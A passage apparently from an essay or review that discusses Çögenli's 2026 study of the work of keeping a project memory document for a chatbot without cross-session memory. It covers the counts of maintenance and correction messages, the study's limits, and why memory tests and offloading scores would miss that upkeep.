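
People also keep notes for AI systems, and maintaining those notes can become a separate task. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) used ChatGPT and Claude to develop two research papers from the same record of earlier work with a chatbot. In that earlier work, Çögenli, an occupational health scholar with no background in software, developed a mobile app alone. The record covers 843 messages in five sessions between April and July 2026. The chatbot's memory across sessions was off, so it began each session without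 access to earlier decisions.

Çögenli therefore kept a project memory document, which went through at least six versions, and a file of rules for how the chatbot should behave. He had to upload the document again for each session and check that the chatbot had read it. At the end of the second session, the chatbot wrote a one-sentence request for him to start the next session with, telling the chatbot to read the document and continue. He used it to open the three remaining sessions. When the chatbot described an earlier decision wrongly, he corrected it from his own memory. In one message he complained, "I have to remind you of the past every time".

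The paper from the Claude conversations, which Çögenli includes as a supplement, states, "Offloading here does not discharge the load. It converts it into maintenance." The paper counts 85 messages that moved information into a lasting document or updated one, 33 that set up or used a routine for starting the next session, and 14 that corrected the shared account of earlier work. The chatbot did part of this maintenance, including writing all 18 messages that settled which version of a document was current.

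Better notes did not clearly reduce the need for corrections. Corrections seemed to become less common over the first four sessions, but the first session was also the longest, and most of its corrections came near the end. Corrections within the first 70 messages of each session did not decline steadily from one session to the next. There were only 14 corrections in total, too few to tell whether better notes reduced the need for them.

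The evidence comes from one person, who also coded the messages and developed the analysis with Claude's help. The record does not show how long he spent on the notes, and it leaves out anything he reread or edited without mentioning it. The study also does not estimate how much work the chatbot saved him. He may have kept some project notes anyway, since an app takes months to build. The study is good evidence that outside memory can create work, but it cannot show whether this was more than the work the chatbot saved him.

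A memory test would not detect the extra work, because the chatbot would pass if it found the right decision in the document, whether the document had taken five minutes to prepare or five hours. The offloading score could also miss the extra work, because it would count manual updates to the notes as work the person would have done without the chatbot, as it does with manual repairs to an AI's code. It would then overstate how much work the chatbot saved.
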